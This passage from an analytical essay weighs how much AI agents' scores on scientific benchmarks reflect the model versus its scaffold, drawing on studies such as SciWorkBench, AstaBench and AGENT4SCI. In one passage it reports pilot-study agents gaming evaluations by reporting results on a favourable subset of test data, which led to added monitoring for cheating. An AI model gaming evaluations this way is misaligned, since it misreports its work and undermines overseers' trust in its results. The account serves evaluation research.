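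Nasri and colleagues then built *gget virus*, a program that applies the website's filters in a fixed way, searches several fields for a location and retries requests that fail. They ran six systems on every query three times, with and without an instruction to use *gget virus*.

| System | Without *gget virus* | With *gget virus* | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 16.9% | 92.8% | 75.9 |
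| Biomni (running Claude Sonnet 4) | 22.5% | 90.0% | 67.5 |
| Edison Analysis | 40.0% | 93.1% | 53.1 |
| GPT-5.2-pro | 67.1% | 98.9% | 31.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 83.2% | 98.3% | 15.1 |
| GPT-5.5 | 91.3% | 99.7% | 8.4 |

The gap between the best and worst systems shrank from 74 points to 10. Most of the difference between GPT-5.5 and Sonnet 4 disappeared once both had a dependable way to fetch records, so the scores in the first column alone are weak evidence that GPT-5.5 understood virology far better.

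Incomplete data can also spoil later steps without warning. *Paving the way for agents in biology* (Luebbert, 2026), an essay on the Anthropic website by one of the tool's developers, describes a query about the 2014 Ebola epidemic that should return 266 sequences. Sonnet 4 returned 106, 15 and 5 in three runs. The researchers used each set to estimate when the viruses last shared a common ancestor. The complete data gave January 2014, and one of the two smaller sets gave 1922. The set of 106 looked plausible and gave April 2014, but it had no sequences from Guinea.

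Accuracy near 100% here shows only that an agent can translate the query into the right settings and report the count, because *gget virus* does almost the entire task. The same team also built the tool and the benchmark, and designed the tool to imitate the website that supplied the correct answers. Some agents still introduced errors by filtering the tool's correct results a second time, and GPT-5.2-pro did not use the tool in 25 runs, despite being instructed to.

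The study is also an independent test of Biomni, because it compared Biomni with plain Sonnet 4, the model Biomni runs on. Biomni's large collection of tools and databases raised accuracy by 5.6 points, or 1.1 standard errors. Giving plain Sonnet 4 the one program that suited the task raised its accuracy by 75.9 points. When both had that program, Biomni scored slightly lower than plain Sonnet 4.

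### Instructions to plan and verify

Workflow control and checks can also be general. LatchBio tried to measure their effect in biology in *Why An Open Source Harness Outperforms Claude Code On Frontier Biology Tasks*, which compares Claude Code with Pi, a minimal open-source scaffold, using Claude Opus 4.8 in both. Pi's instructions describe the model as a coding assistant, list what it can do with files and commands, and add little else. Claude Code's instructions include making a plan, keeping a to-do list, verifying the work and claiming no more than the evidence supports.

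Claude Code scored 4.8 points higher than Pi on ScBench-Long, a set of 21 long tasks, and 4.6 points lower on TxBench-PP, a set of 100 short ones. The model attempted each task three times in each scaffold. LatchBio's *Benchmarking AI Agents on Long-Horizon Single-Cell Biology* reports that Claude Code passed 16 of 63 runs on the long tasks, so Pi must have passed about 13. With 300 runs each on the short tasks, Pi passed about 14 more than Claude Code.

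The company picked one example from each set. The long task uses data from mouse lung tumours that all have the same cancer-driving mutation, and the agent must say which signalling pathway differs most between old and young animals. The largest change was a fall in MAPK, a pathway that drives growth, in the old mice. The inflammatory pathway was also more active in the old mice, consistent with the known effect of ageing on inflammation. The model calculated these changes correctly in both scaffolds. In Pi it answered with the inflammatory pathway, citing what is known about ageing, while in Claude Code's successful runs it answered with MAPK, based on its calculations.

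In the short task, the agent sees microscope images of three drug candidates tested on healthy and cancerous tissue, and has to decide which, if any, should go forward. The correct answer is none, because no candidate both kills the tumour and spares the healthy tissue. In Pi, the model reached that answer in 8 to 12 steps. In Claude Code, it took 27 to 30 steps and cost about twice as much. There it wrote several scripts to measure the images and recommended a candidate in all three runs.

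LatchBio then added instructions to Pi while keeping the model, tools, tasks and grader the same. In one version, it told the model to plan with a to-do list and verify its result. In another, it told the model to make minimal claims and to report no difference when an effect was small. A third version combined the two. The planning and verification instructions came closest to reproducing Claude Code's pattern of better results on long tasks and worse results on short ones. The instruction to make minimal claims lowered scores on both long and short tasks.

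LatchBio concludes that instructions, not tools, explain the difference between the scaffolds. Instructions are a plausible explanation, but the data are thin. The lead on long tasks is three runs, which is 0.6 standard errors if all 63 runs were independent and less if they weren't. The lead on short tasks would be between 0.6 and 1.1 standard errors if pass rates were near 50%. LatchBio also didn't vary the tools, so the experiment can't rule out that they matter. In LatchBio's *Verifiable Benchmarking of Long-Horizon Spatial Biology*, GPT-5.5 passed 8 of 72 runs in Pi and the same number in Codex, so a fuller scaffold doesn't always help on long tasks.

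The company also reports that the four versions of Pi's instructions together solved 14 points more of the long tasks than the best single version, and 8 points more of the short ones. It takes this as evidence that different instructions suit different tasks, but the four versions had twelve attempts at each task between them and a single version had three, so the combined figure would be higher even if all four sets of instructions were identical.

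If the image example is typical, telling a model to verify its answer, unlike running a software test, gives it no new information about whether the answer is right. With nothing to compare the answer against, the model can abandon a correct one after further analysis. A check that a scientist has written for a particular instrument or type of study would at least give the model an outside standard.

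### Guidance from someone who knows the method

*ASI-Bench* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) measured how much agents depend on being told how to do the research. The benchmark has 60 projects in 11 fields, and each project comes in four versions with the same data, required outputs and scoring. In one project, the agent receives measurements of a quantity that varies over a surface and has to predict how that quantity will change. The fullest version supplies the governing equation and a procedure for solving it. The next gives only the class of equation and suitable numerical approaches, and the third leaves the agent to choose both.

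| What the agent receives | Average score out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Goal, data, method and full procedure | 50.91 |
| Goal, data and method | 29.10 |
| Goal and data | 26.62 |
| Goal and data, plus irrelevant information | 26.99 |

Averaged over 18 model-scaffold pairs, the score falls from 50.91 when the agent is given the full procedure to 26.62 when it must choose the method itself. About 90% of that fall comes from removing the procedure, and only 2.5 points come from leaving the choice of method to the agent. Zhou and colleagues conclude that the main difficulty is turning a known method into a working procedure. But the small second drop doesn't prove that agents choose methods well, because an agent that can't carry out a method gains nothing from being told its name. The full procedure also includes parameter settings, some of which competent scientists may choose differently, and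 an agent that knows the reference solution's settings is more likely to match its results.

The amount of guidance can also change the gap between models. With the full procedure, Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code scored 72.3, and GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, at its second-highest reasoning setting, scored 62.8. With only the goal and data, they had to work out the procedure themselves and scored 40.7 and 40.9. Opus 5 was run only once per task.

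This guidance should be counted separately from the scaffold, because the person who wrote the procedure already knew the project and a method that works for it. A developer finishes a scaffold before the task arrives, and its instructions have to help with problems that nobody has solved yet. When an agent gets a full procedure, a person has already made many of the scientific decisions, so the score measures the agent's ability to follow a plan more than its ability to do research. *PersonaScienceBench* (2026), which lets an agent consult a simulated researcher who knows some of ASI-Bench's method advice, likewise classes the results as collaboration, separate from autonomous performance.

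The boundary is less clear in practice. "Expect few genes per cell with this instrument" helps with many datasets, while "keep cells with at least ten genes" may settle the one decision a task was meant to test. A scaffold full of instructions like the second would do well on its developer's benchmark and much worse elsewhere. One way to detect this is to freeze the scaffold and test it on tasks from laboratories that had no part in building it.

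### Whether stronger models still need the help

In the virus study, the tool's benefit shrinks as the models improve, from 76 points for Sonnet 4 to 8 for GPT-5.5. Luebbert writes that the benefit could approach zero very soon, once agents can handle messy websites on their own.

*AstaBench* (Bragg, D'Arcy and colleagues, 2025) tested 57 agents on more than 2,400 problems in literature search, coding, data analysis and complete research projects. The team's specialised system, Asta v0, scored 53.0%. The best general agent, which ran GPT-5 in ReAct, a simple loop of reasoning and tool calls, scored 44.0%. Asta v0 passes each problem to one of five specialised helpers, and the models they use are all older than GPT-5, according to Ai2's announcement of the benchmark, also titled *AstaBench* (2025). The newer model in a plain loop therefore didn't make up for the lack of a specialised design.

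But most of the specialised agents got worse when Bragg and colleagues put GPT-5 into them, while ReAct improved. On a set of 45 tasks that involve running machine-learning experiments from published papers, GPT-5 in ReAct scored 25 points higher than the older model o3. Bragg and colleagues suggest that OpenAI may have trained GPT-5 on loops like ReAct and so made it less adaptable to other workflows, and that specialised workflows may lose value if this continues. If they are right, a specialised scaffold can fall behind because developers train their models for the common scaffolds, even if the models have learned no more science.

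Ai2 built both the benchmark and Asta v0, which seems to have given its system a small advantage. After the first release, Ai2 reworded the instructions for the literature search tasks to reflect the scoring more fairly, and general agents improved on one of those tasks. Asta v0 had replaced those instructions with its own from the start. GPT-5 in ReAct rose only from 43.3% to 44.0% overall after the change.

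*Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (Rodionov, 2026) tested whether a specialised scaffold keeps its lead over a general one with stronger models. The tasks are 25 puzzle games from ARC-AGI-3 whose rules the agent has to discover by playing, so the results may not carry over to science. The general scaffold uses the same code and instructions in every environment. The specialised one organises the agent's observations by game level, makes the agent keep a written description of how the game works, and decides when to restart after a loss. It gives the agent no extra facts about the games.

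| Model and reasoning setting | General scaffold | Specialised scaffold | Lead in points | Share of the shortfall removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, high | 34.9% | 53.2% | 18.3 | 28% |
| GPT-5.5, extra high | 52.4% | 71.1% | 18.8 | 39% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, extra high | 77.3% | 92.2% | 14.9 | 66% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, maximum | 91.0% | 97.9% | 6.9 | 76% |

The specialised scaffold's lead, measured in points, shrinks by more than half from the first row to the last. But with Sol at its maximum setting, the general scaffold is nine points short of a perfect score, so an 18-point lead is impossible. The last column gives the share of the distance to 100% that the specialised scaffold closes, and this share grows as the model improves. The virus study looks similar on this measure, with *gget virus* removing 91% of Sonnet 4's errors and 97% of GPT-5.5's. A shrinking lead on an easy benchmark is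 therefore weak evidence that stronger models no longer need specialised scaffolds, and harder tasks would be a better test.

Rodionov also moved one part of the specialised scaffold into the general one, a short script that decides when to restart a game. The agent in the general scaffold already had the rule for this decision, but letting the script apply it closed between 34% and 60% of the gap between the two scaffolds. It seems that even strong models don't reliably follow a procedure they have been given. More computation may explain part of the specialised scaffold's benefit, because it cost 4.5 times as much as the general one with the weakest configuration and 1.5 times as much with the strongest.

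Strong models might also write specialised material for themselves. *SkillsBench* (2026) tested this on 87 tasks from software, science, finance and other fields. Packs of instructions and programs written by human experts raised pass rates by 18 to 25 points in three model-scaffold pairs. When agents wrote their own packs before starting, their pass rates were 8 to 12 points lower than with no packs. *Skill∞* (2026) got much better results on the same benchmark with a system that improves the packs automatically. Agents passed 60.7% of the tasks with its packs, 56.4% with the human-written ones and 45.5% with none. Models may therefore take over much of the work of building a scaffold, even where the finished scaffold still helps.

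Luebbert argues that tools like *gget virus* are worth keeping even if strong models catch up, because an agent that works out the same database query from scratch each time costs more, takes longer and is harder to audit than one that calls a fixed program.

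## Separating the model's contribution from the scaffold's

The argument from equal coding scores holds only if a gap on scientific tasks comes from the models and not from their scaffolds. This needs testing, because LatchBio's scaffold alone raised Claude Opus 4.5's score by more than ten points. We can use results from several models in several scaffolds to separate the model's contribution to a score from the scaffold's.

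### The parts of a score

Wang, Zhao and Ding (2026), in *MedicalHarness*, write the score of model $m$ in scaffold $s$ as a sum:

$$y_{ms} = \mu + \alpha_m + \beta_s + \gamma_{ms} + \varepsilon$$

- $\mu$ is the overall mean across all models and scaffolds.
- $\alpha_m$ is the model effect, the distance between the model's average over all scaffolds and $\mu$.
- $\beta_s$ is the scaffold effect, the distance between the scaffold's average over all models and $\mu$.
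- $\gamma_{ms}$ is the interaction. It is positive if the model does better in this scaffold than the other terms predict.
- $\varepsilon$ is the variation between repeated runs of the same pair.

When two models run in the same scaffold, $\mu$ and $\beta_s$ cancel, so the gap between the models is the difference between their model effects plus the difference between their interactions, apart from run-to-run variation. The gap is the same in every scaffold if the interactions are all zero, but if they are large, which model scores higher can depend on the scaffold.

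### Two models that change places

*SciWorkBench* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 98 tasks in biology, chemistry, materials science and physics, selected from 647 candidates. In one task, the agent receives measurements of ruthenium oxide catalysts and must decide which of five explanations best accounts for their differences in stability. A grading agent scores each submission from 0 to 100 using criteria written by experts.

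The nine models ran in 13 model-scaffold pairs, and only four models ran in both Claude Code and Codex. The last two columns below show the formula's results for those four.

| Model | Claude Code | Codex | Model effect | Interaction in Claude Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 47.42 | 40.82 | +6.9 | +3.3 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 46.97 | 32.85 | +2.7 | +7.1 |
| Seed2.1 Pro | 32.04 | 37.63 | −2.3 | −2.8 |
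| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 22.12 | 37.59 | −7.3 | −7.7 |

GLM-5.3-Flash leads Gemini 3.5 Flash by 24.85 points in Claude Code and trails it by 4.74 in Codex. GLM's model effect is 10.1 points higher than Gemini's. The interactions add 14.8 points to that difference in Claude Code and subtract 14.8 in Codex.

The four models average 37.1 in Claude Code and 37.2 in Codex, so the average scaffold effect is almost zero. This average can hide scaffold effects that raise some models' scores and lower others'. The interaction between model and scaffold accounts for 53% of the variation among the eight scores, including run-to-run variation, which these scores can't separate from the interaction. Model effects account for the other 47%.

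Chance is unlikely to explain all of this. GLM's lead over Gemini changes by 29.6 points between the two scaffolds. If the four scores vary independently, that change is about 3.1 standard errors even in the least certain case, where each of the 98 tasks scores either 0 or 100. The reversal is less certain, since Gemini's lead in Codex could be as little as 0.7 standard errors under the same assumption. But Gemini scores higher than GLM in all three of the benchmark's fields in Codex, and lower in all three in Claude Code.

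The two best model-scaffold pairs nearly tied, with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex scoring 57.38 and Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code scoring 57.31. Neither model ran in the other's scaffold, so differences between the scaffolds could have cancelled out a real difference between the models. The choice of reasoning settings and grader also affects the comparison. Sol ran at its maximum reasoning setting and Opus 5 at "high", and the grading agent was itself Sol in Codex. Zhang and colleagues removed the models' names from the material it graded, but it could still give higher scores to work done in its own style.

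The leading model also depends on the field. Sol leads in biology with 54.46, Opus 5 in chemistry and materials science with 67.59, and Qwen3.8-Max in physics with 57.23, about one point ahead of Sol. The better scaffold for a given model can change with the field too. For example, Seed2.1 Pro scores higher with Codex on biology and chemistry but higher with Claude Code on physics.

### Failures that a scaffold might prevent

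Zhang and colleagues describe three types of failure, using selected examples that don't show how common each type is.

Some agents know the relevant science but don't turn it into the right procedure. In a task on proteins from gut microbes and their human host, the raw instrument files were unavailable, and the agent made up a simulated analysis from reference tables. Other agents combine different kinds of evidence badly. When measuring nanoparticles in microscope images, some estimated sizes by eye, and others relied on brightness alone and counted background structures as particles.

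Agents also often fail to correct an earlier choice. In an X-ray diffraction task, a chemically implausible crystal structure should make the analyst reconsider the symmetry assumed at the start, but agents tended to keep refining the same structure. Their checks usually covered whether the code ran and the files existed.

Better tools or checks might prevent several of these errors. In a task on electron microscope images, the agent lacked the specialist software and couldn't install it, so it switched to a simple substitute that skipped essential steps. Zhang and colleagues class this as limited self-correction, but the agent wouldn't have needed a substitute if the scaffold had included the software.

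The grading criteria may also reward habits that a scaffold encourages. In the catalyst task, auditing the input files is worth 20 of the 100 points and choosing the right explanation is worth 5. A scaffold that makes an agent list and check its files could raise the score without improving the agent's scientific judgement.

### A study in which the scaffold hardly mattered

*AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues, 2026) reached nearly the opposite conclusion, based on more than 25,000 agent runs in eight domains. In some domains the agent carries out a known procedure, such as simulating a molten material, while in others it has to form and test hypotheses, for instance by adding reagents to identify the metal ions in an unknown solution.

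One study ran GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-OSS-120B in two scaffolds. In one, ReAct, the model writes its reasoning and tool calls as a single text. In the other, it calls tools through a structured interface.

To separate the causes of success, one study first gave each language model written questions on the knowledge and reasoning that each domain requires, and estimated its abilities from the answers. The study then built a statistical model that predicts success on the agent tasks from these abilities, the domain, the scope of the task, the scaffold and the level of detail in the tool descriptions. Reasoning ability accounted for 41.4% of the variance that the statistical model explained, the domain and scope of the task for 30.1%, and the scaffold for 1.5%.

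With only three models, the 41.4% doesn't establish that reasoning is the cause. Any other quality that separates the three models in the same way would predict success just as well. The finding that the models differed far more than the scaffolds is better supported, because the raw scores show it in nearly every domain.

### What the agents did with evidence

Ríos-García and colleagues also examined how agents reached their answers. A language model labelled the steps in a sample of trajectories as hypotheses, tests, evidence, judgements, updates or commitments, and recorded how the steps depended on one another. In 68% of trajectories, the agent obtained a result and went on without using it. In 53%, it stated a hypothesis that it never tested. It revised a belief because of contrary evidence in only 26%, and used several independent tests to check one hypothesis in 7%.

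The labels seem reasonably reliable, since they matched human experts' labels about 96% of the time on 25 trajectories. But the sample came only from ReAct, so we can't tell from it whether agents in the other scaffold behave the same way.

The structure of the reasoning was similar across models, so these habits also don't explain why one model beats another. The stronger models did better because they recalled more relevant knowledge and carried out procedures more accurately. Ignoring a result doesn't always lead to failure either. Agents ignored results most often in the procedural domains, in 82% of trajectories, where they also succeeded most.

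In a further experiment, Ríos-García and colleagues gave agents part of an earlier run, including its reasoning, tool calls and results, and let them continue from there. In procedural domains, such as training a model to predict a material's properties, one or two steps from a successful run were enough to raise the success rate. In three harder domains (identifying ions, working out molecular structures from spectra and planning chemical syntheses), agents improved only when they received all but the last one or two steps.

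Ríos-García and colleagues conclude that better scaffolds alone can't repair the agents' reasoning, but the experiment supports a narrower conclusion. The opening steps of a successful run may be routine, such as requesting a spectrum, in which case the agent would probably have taken them anyway. The difficult decisions may come later. A scaffold could still help with those, for example with a program that checks whether a proposed molecule fits every spectrum, but the experiment didn't test that kind of help.

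### Why both results can hold

The share of score variance that a scaffold explains depends on how much the models' scores differ. Suppose three models average 20, 50 and 80 points across two scaffolds, and each model scores five points higher with one scaffold than with the other. The choice of scaffold then explains 1% of the variance. If the models average 48, 50 and 52 instead, the same five-point difference explains 70%.

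The models Ríos-García and colleagues tested differed so widely in ability that scaffolds could explain little of the difference in their performance. On reasoning about unknown ions, the strongest and weakest models were more than five standard units apart, and in two domains two of the three models lacked most of the required knowledge. Matched pairs are chosen to be close in ability, at least in coding, so a scaffold effect of the same size could account for much more of the difference between them.

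The two scaffolds were also similar, with the same tools, task descriptions and scoring but different ways for the model to express an action. Ríos-García and colleagues count tools as part of the environment, so their 1.5% figure excludes much of what a domain-tailored scaffold changes. Claude Code and Codex differ in more ways, and a developer may have trained its models on its own scaffold's tool formats.

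Finally, their statistical model gives each scaffold a single effect across all models, so it can't represent a scaffold that helps one model and hinders another. The same kind of analysis on the four SciWorkBench models would attribute less than 0.01% of the variance to the scaffold, despite the 15-point swings.

Interactions between model and scaffold aren't always large, though. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) reports that they accounted for only 0.5% of the variance in an experiment with six models, four scaffolds and four benchmarks. That experiment measured safe behaviour rather than ability. It analysed 60,112 individual pass-or-fail outcomes, which vary much more than averages over many tasks, so the 0.5% isn't directly comparable with the 53% on SciWorkBench.

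### Equal totals from different tasks

A scaffold can also change which tasks a model solves without changing its total. *scBench-Long* (Diks, Yang et al., 2026) tested five models on LatchBio's 21 long biology tasks, running each model in two scaffolds with three attempts per task. GPT-5.5 passed 10 of 63 runs in each scaffold, Codex and Pi, but on partly different tasks. The other four models' totals differed between scaffolds by one to four runs. For each of the five models, the number of passes changed on three to six tasks.

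Diks and colleagues take this as evidence that results depend on the scaffold, but repeated runs in the same scaffold would also produce such changes. If an agent has a one-in-three chance of solving a task, two sets of three attempts will give different numbers of passes about two thirds of the time. Across six such tasks, the number of passes would change on four, on average, even if the scaffold stayed the same.

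A better test compares changing the scaffold with rerunning the same setup. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) includes both, on 15 tasks in which an agent serves a simulated retail customer. GPT-4o solved four fewer tasks with ReAct than with tool calling. Rerunning Claude Sonnet 4.6 in an identical setup changed its score by two tasks, so some of the apparent scaffold effect in small tests is likely to be chance.

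Coding tests have the same problem on a larger scale. In *ReCreate*, Hao, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared five leading open-source scaffolds, all running GPT-4o, on 300 SWE-bench issues. The best scaffold solved 147 issues, and the others solved between 102 and 119. Together they solved 184 different issues, but only 52 were solved by all five.

Hao and colleagues describe the 37 issues that the best scaffold missed as failures that a better scaffold could fix. Some of them may be, but pooling attempts raises the total even without a better scaffold, as with LatchBio's four versions of Pi. Comparing the scaffolds' individual totals avoids this problem. The best scaffold solved 49% of the issues and the next best 40%, a lead of about 2.3 standard errors. When the scaffold alone makes that much difference, a weaker model with a better scaffold can tie a stronger model on a coding benchmark.

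### Estimating abilities from incomplete leaderboards

Most leaderboards include only a few of the possible model-scaffold pairs. Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Psychometrics*, estimate separate abilities for models and scaffolds from such data, using results from four coding benchmarks. Their method comes from item response theory, which psychologists developed to measure the ability of test-takers and the difficulty of exam questions together. The probability that model $m$ in scaffold $s$ solves task $j$ is

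$$P = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta_m+\theta_s-\beta_j)}}$$

Here $\theta_m$ is the model's ability, $\theta_s$ is the scaffold's ability and $\beta_j$ is the task's difficulty. If the two abilities add up to the difficulty, the agent has a 50% chance of solving the task.

The estimates are 2.6 for Claude Opus 4.5, −0.7 for the Claude Code scaffold and 0.8 for another scaffold, ForgeCode. On a task of difficulty 2.9, the average for a benchmark about making programs faster, the formula gives Opus 4.5 a 27% chance of success in Claude Code and 62% in ForgeCode.

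The method separates the model's ability from the scaffold's by linking model-scaffold pairs that share a model or a scaffold. Suppose model A has run in scaffolds X and Y, but model B has run only in Y. A's two results show how much better X is than Y, and the results in Y show how much better A is than B. Adding the difference between X and Y to B's result in Y predicts how B would do in X.

A scaffold's effect on one model predicts its effect on another only if the scaffold helps both models equally. GLM scores 14 points lower in Codex than in Claude Code. Subtracting the same 14 points from Gemini's Claude Code score of 22 predicts a score of 8 in Codex, but Gemini actually scores 37.59 there.

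Ge and colleagues tested the method on pairs left out of the data. They measured how often it gave a randomly chosen success a higher probability than a randomly chosen failure. Guessing would score 50%. On SWE-bench Verified, the method was right about 93% of the time, compared with 85% for a baseline that used only the difficulty of each task.

This is good evidence that the method makes useful predictions, but weaker evidence that the model's and scaffold's abilities add. When Ge and colleagues replaced the sum with the larger of the two abilities, accuracy on held-out results fell only from 93.9% to 93.7%. A measure that barely distinguishes these two formulas could easily fail to detect an interaction. They also let sensitivity to the scaffold vary between models, which brought no improvement.

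The scaffold estimates are less certain than the model estimates because 46 of the 72 scaffolds appear with only one model. When such a pair scores well, we can't tell whether the scaffold is good in general or just suits that model. Claude Code's low estimate comes only from Terminal-Bench 2.0, where Opus 4.5 did better in several other scaffolds. On CORE-Bench, the same model did far better in Claude Code than in the two alternatives. A scaffold's ability on one benchmark may therefore not carry over to another.

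Ge and colleagues expect the additive assumption to become less reliable as developers train models together with specialised scaffolds. The large interactions on SciWorkBench are consistent with this, but they could also be due to its different kind of tasks.

### Each laboratory's model in its own scaffold

Terminal-Bench-Science tested Opus 5 in Anthropic's Claude Code and Sol in OpenAI's Codex. Leaving out run-to-run variation, the gap between them is

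$$(\alpha_{\text{Opus}}-\alpha_{\text{Sol}})+(\beta_{\text{Claude Code}}-\beta_{\text{Codex}})+(\gamma_{\text{Opus, Claude Code}}-\gamma_{\text{Sol, Codex}})$$

The benchmark measures only the total, 7.6 points. More tasks or attempts would make that figure more precise but couldn't separate its three parts. The design can show a customer which company's product works better, but not which model is better at science.

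Running models in the same scaffold removes the effect of scaffold differences. This works for models from one company, and for models from different companies in a shared scaffold such as mini-SWE-agent. It doesn't remove the interaction between model and scaffold, because a scaffold may suit one model better than another, as Claude Code suits GLM better than Gemini.

Some gaps are probably too large for the scaffold to explain. GPT-6 Astra leads Opus 5 by 38 points on Terminal-Bench-Science. If the scaffold explained the whole gap, Opus 5 would gain 38 points in Astra's. Switching between Claude Code and Codex changed scores on SciWorkBench by at most 15.5 points. Opus 4.5 did gain 36 points on CORE-Bench when it moved to Claude Code, but its previous scaffold was weaker, and Opus 5 already runs in Claude Code. The scaffold could much more easily explain the 7.6-point gap between Opus 5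 and Sol.

The argument about coding scores doesn't require fully separating the model's contribution from the scaffold's. If a model uses the same scaffold on both tests, and the scaffold raises its coding and science scores by the same amount, the scaffold can't turn a tie in coding into a gap in science. It could create such a gap if it helped one model more with science than with coding. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) explains that estimating this effect requires results for the same model-scaffold pair on several benchmarks, which few pairs have. In the safety experiment, a scaffold's effect did depend on the benchmark, and this dependence accounted for about three times as much variance as the scaffold's average effect.

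### What a fully crossed test would cost

In a fully crossed design, every model runs in every scaffold on every task. Wang and colleagues tested five open-weight models in five scaffolds on 107 medical tasks this way, running each combination three times, for a total of 8,025 runs. The scaffold and its interaction with the model accounted for about a quarter of the variance in scores, and no scaffold was best for every model and task. The scaffolds included Claude Code and Codex, but the models were fairly small, with 26 to 120 billion parameters, so the share may differ for leading models.

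Their design also shows that scaffolds usually differed more in how often the agent gave any answer than in how well it did on questions it answered in every scaffold. Gemini's low score in Claude Code could have a similar cause, such as runs that ended early. If so, the score would be a poor measure of Gemini's scientific ability. Wang and colleagues also built a scaffold that let them switch off planning, summaries of old messages or direct access to tools one at a time, so they could trace an effect to a single part.

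The price depends mostly on how long the tasks take. Ge and colleagues put the average cost of running an agent on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified at $350 to $500, or up to a dollar per task, so 8,025 runs would cost about $6,000 to $8,000. Research tasks can take far longer. In *Grow a Research World for AI-Scientists*, Lu, Konan and Liu (2026) turned 1,000 AI papers into research tasks, and agents worked on each attempt for 5.4 hours on average. Testing every model on all 1,000 tasks was too expensive, so they used ten. At 5.4 hours each, 8,025 attempts would take almost five years if run one after another, though many could run at the same time.

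Testing one matched pair of models would take far fewer runs. Half of the grid already exists for Opus 5 and Sol on Terminal-Bench-Science. The other half, Opus 5 in Codex and Sol in Claude Code, would take 420 more runs. If Opus 5 led by a similar margin in both scaffolds, the scaffold would be unlikely to explain its lead. If each model won only in its own company's scaffold, the result would apply to the combinations of model and scaffold rather than to the models alone.

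The interaction between model and scaffold is a difference between two gaps, so its standard error is about 1.4 times that of a single gap, and estimating it with the same precision takes about twice as many tasks. To show that the scaffold affects science differently from coding, researchers would also have to run the same four model-scaffold pairs on a coding benchmark.

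## Scientific tasks on which engineering skill goes far

Some scientific work consists of building software that makes predictions from data, and a good engineer can do a lot of it while knowing little about the field. The argument from equal coding scores, that scientific tasks need something those scores do not capture, is therefore weaker for this kind of work.

### Improving published models in twelve hours

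*Automating ML for Science* (Zhong, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested this kind of work with AGENT4SCI, a collection of 20 machine-learning benchmarks from 11 scientific domains. In each one, scientists have published a model that predicts something, such as how much carbon a forest will hold or which trees in an aerial photograph are dead. The agent receives the paper, code, data and scoring rule, and has 12 hours and eight H200 GPUs to try to beat the best published model.

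The agent never sees the test data. A second agent runs the finished model on that data, and a third reads the trajectory to look for cheating. Zhong and colleagues added these safeguards after a pilot study in which agents gamed the evaluation on 5 of 12 tasks, for instance by reporting results only for a favourable part of the test set. They found no cheating in the main runs.

On every benchmark, at least one of the four agents beat the published model. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so on 19 of the 20 and tied on the other. Claude Opus 4.6 had the largest average gain, 10.4% relative to the published score, although it fell below the published model on two benchmarks. A few gains are small enough to be luck. On a protein benchmark, the best agent improved on the published score by only 1.1%, and four Opus runs on an astronomy benchmark ranged from a loss of 0.3% to a gain of 0.9%.

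An average of relative gains depends heavily on how well the published models score. On the astronomy benchmark, the published model already scores 82.79 out of 100, so a perfect model would gain only 21%. PFDelta and Mars-Bench, which have more room for improvement, account for more than half of Opus's total gain.

| Agent | Mean gain, all 20 benchmarks | Mean gain without PFDelta and Mars-Bench |
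|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code | 10.4% | 5.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 in Claude Code | 9.6% | 6.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro in Gemini CLI | 6.8% | 4.4% |
| GPT-5.4 in Codex | 4.4% | 4.2% |

On the other 18 benchmarks, the four agents score within two percentage points of one another, as one would expect if most of the gains came from techniques that all four models know.

Opus read new results and planned further experiments for the full 12 hours, while GPT-5.4 usually wrote one long script within the first hour and waited for it to finish. Zhong and colleagues attribute GPT-5.4's low average to this habit rather than to weaker ability.

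### Separating engineering from insight

Most of the successful techniques were standard. In one Mars-Bench task, finding cones in images of Mars, Opus replaced the published model's object detector, RetinaNet, with another well-known one, Faster R-CNN, and the score rose from 16.5 to 30.4. For the forest carbon forecasts, Opus trained 14 versions of the published model and combined their predictions, which cut the error by 14.7%. Neither change requires much knowledge of Mars or forests.

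Zhong and colleagues used two methods to separate engineering from insight into the science. First, they sorted the techniques in each run into seven categories. Opus relied on tuning hyperparameters (settings chosen before training, such as the learning rate) in 56% of tasks and on changing the model's architecture in 44%. It rarely used techniques designed for the particular scientific problem.

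Second, they ran Opus again with the same time and hardware but let it change only the hyperparameters.

| Benchmark | Mean gain over four normal runs | Gain from tuning alone |
|---|---|---|
| ATAT (changing objects in the sky) | 0.5% | 0.2% |
| DART-Eval (activity of DNA regions) | 6.1% | 2.7% |
| TIDMAD (dark-matter signals) | 7.5% | 3.5% |
| CheMixHub (properties of mixtures) | 11.6% | 1.4% |
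| Mars-Bench (features on Mars) | 45.9% | 4.3% |
| PFDelta (flows in a power grid) | 47.9% | 4.6% |

Tuning explains only about a tenth of the three largest gains. But the restricted run allowed only tuning, so it also excluded ordinary engineering such as swapping one standard detector for another. The experiment therefore doesn't show how much of the remaining gain came from engineering and how much from insight.

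PFDelta is the hardest case to classify. The model predicts the voltages in an electricity grid, and its score measures how far those voltages violate the rule that power must balance at every point. Opus made two routine adjustments and added a version of this rule to the model's training loss. Zhong and colleagues count the added rule as domain insight in their appendix. If they are right, nearly a third of Opus's total gain came from one insight, and their conclusion that the gains came almost entirely from engineering is true of most benchmarks but not of the total.

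The engineering gains were also more consistent across runs. Opus improved Mars-Bench by 44% to 48% in each of four runs. On PFDelta it gained about 65% in two runs and about 30% in the other two, where it missed the useful change to the training.

These results are good evidence that engineering skill can advance a scientific model, but coding benchmarks measure only part of the skill involved. Training models and comparing experiments is different work from repairing a repository until its tests pass. Zhong and colleagues also didn't have human researchers attempt the same tasks, so it's unclear how hard the improvements were to find. Half of the published models had fixed, untuned hyperparameters, which may have left easy gains.

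### Matching results from Nature journals

*NatureBench* (Wang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) has 90 tasks from papers in six Nature-family journals. Each task gives the agent a paper's problem and data without its method. The agent has four hours, at most one GPU and no web search. It can submit solutions repeatedly and see each one's score.

The tasks use 81 different measures of quality, so the benchmark converts each result into a relative gap:

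$$g = \frac{m - m^*}{|m^*|}$$

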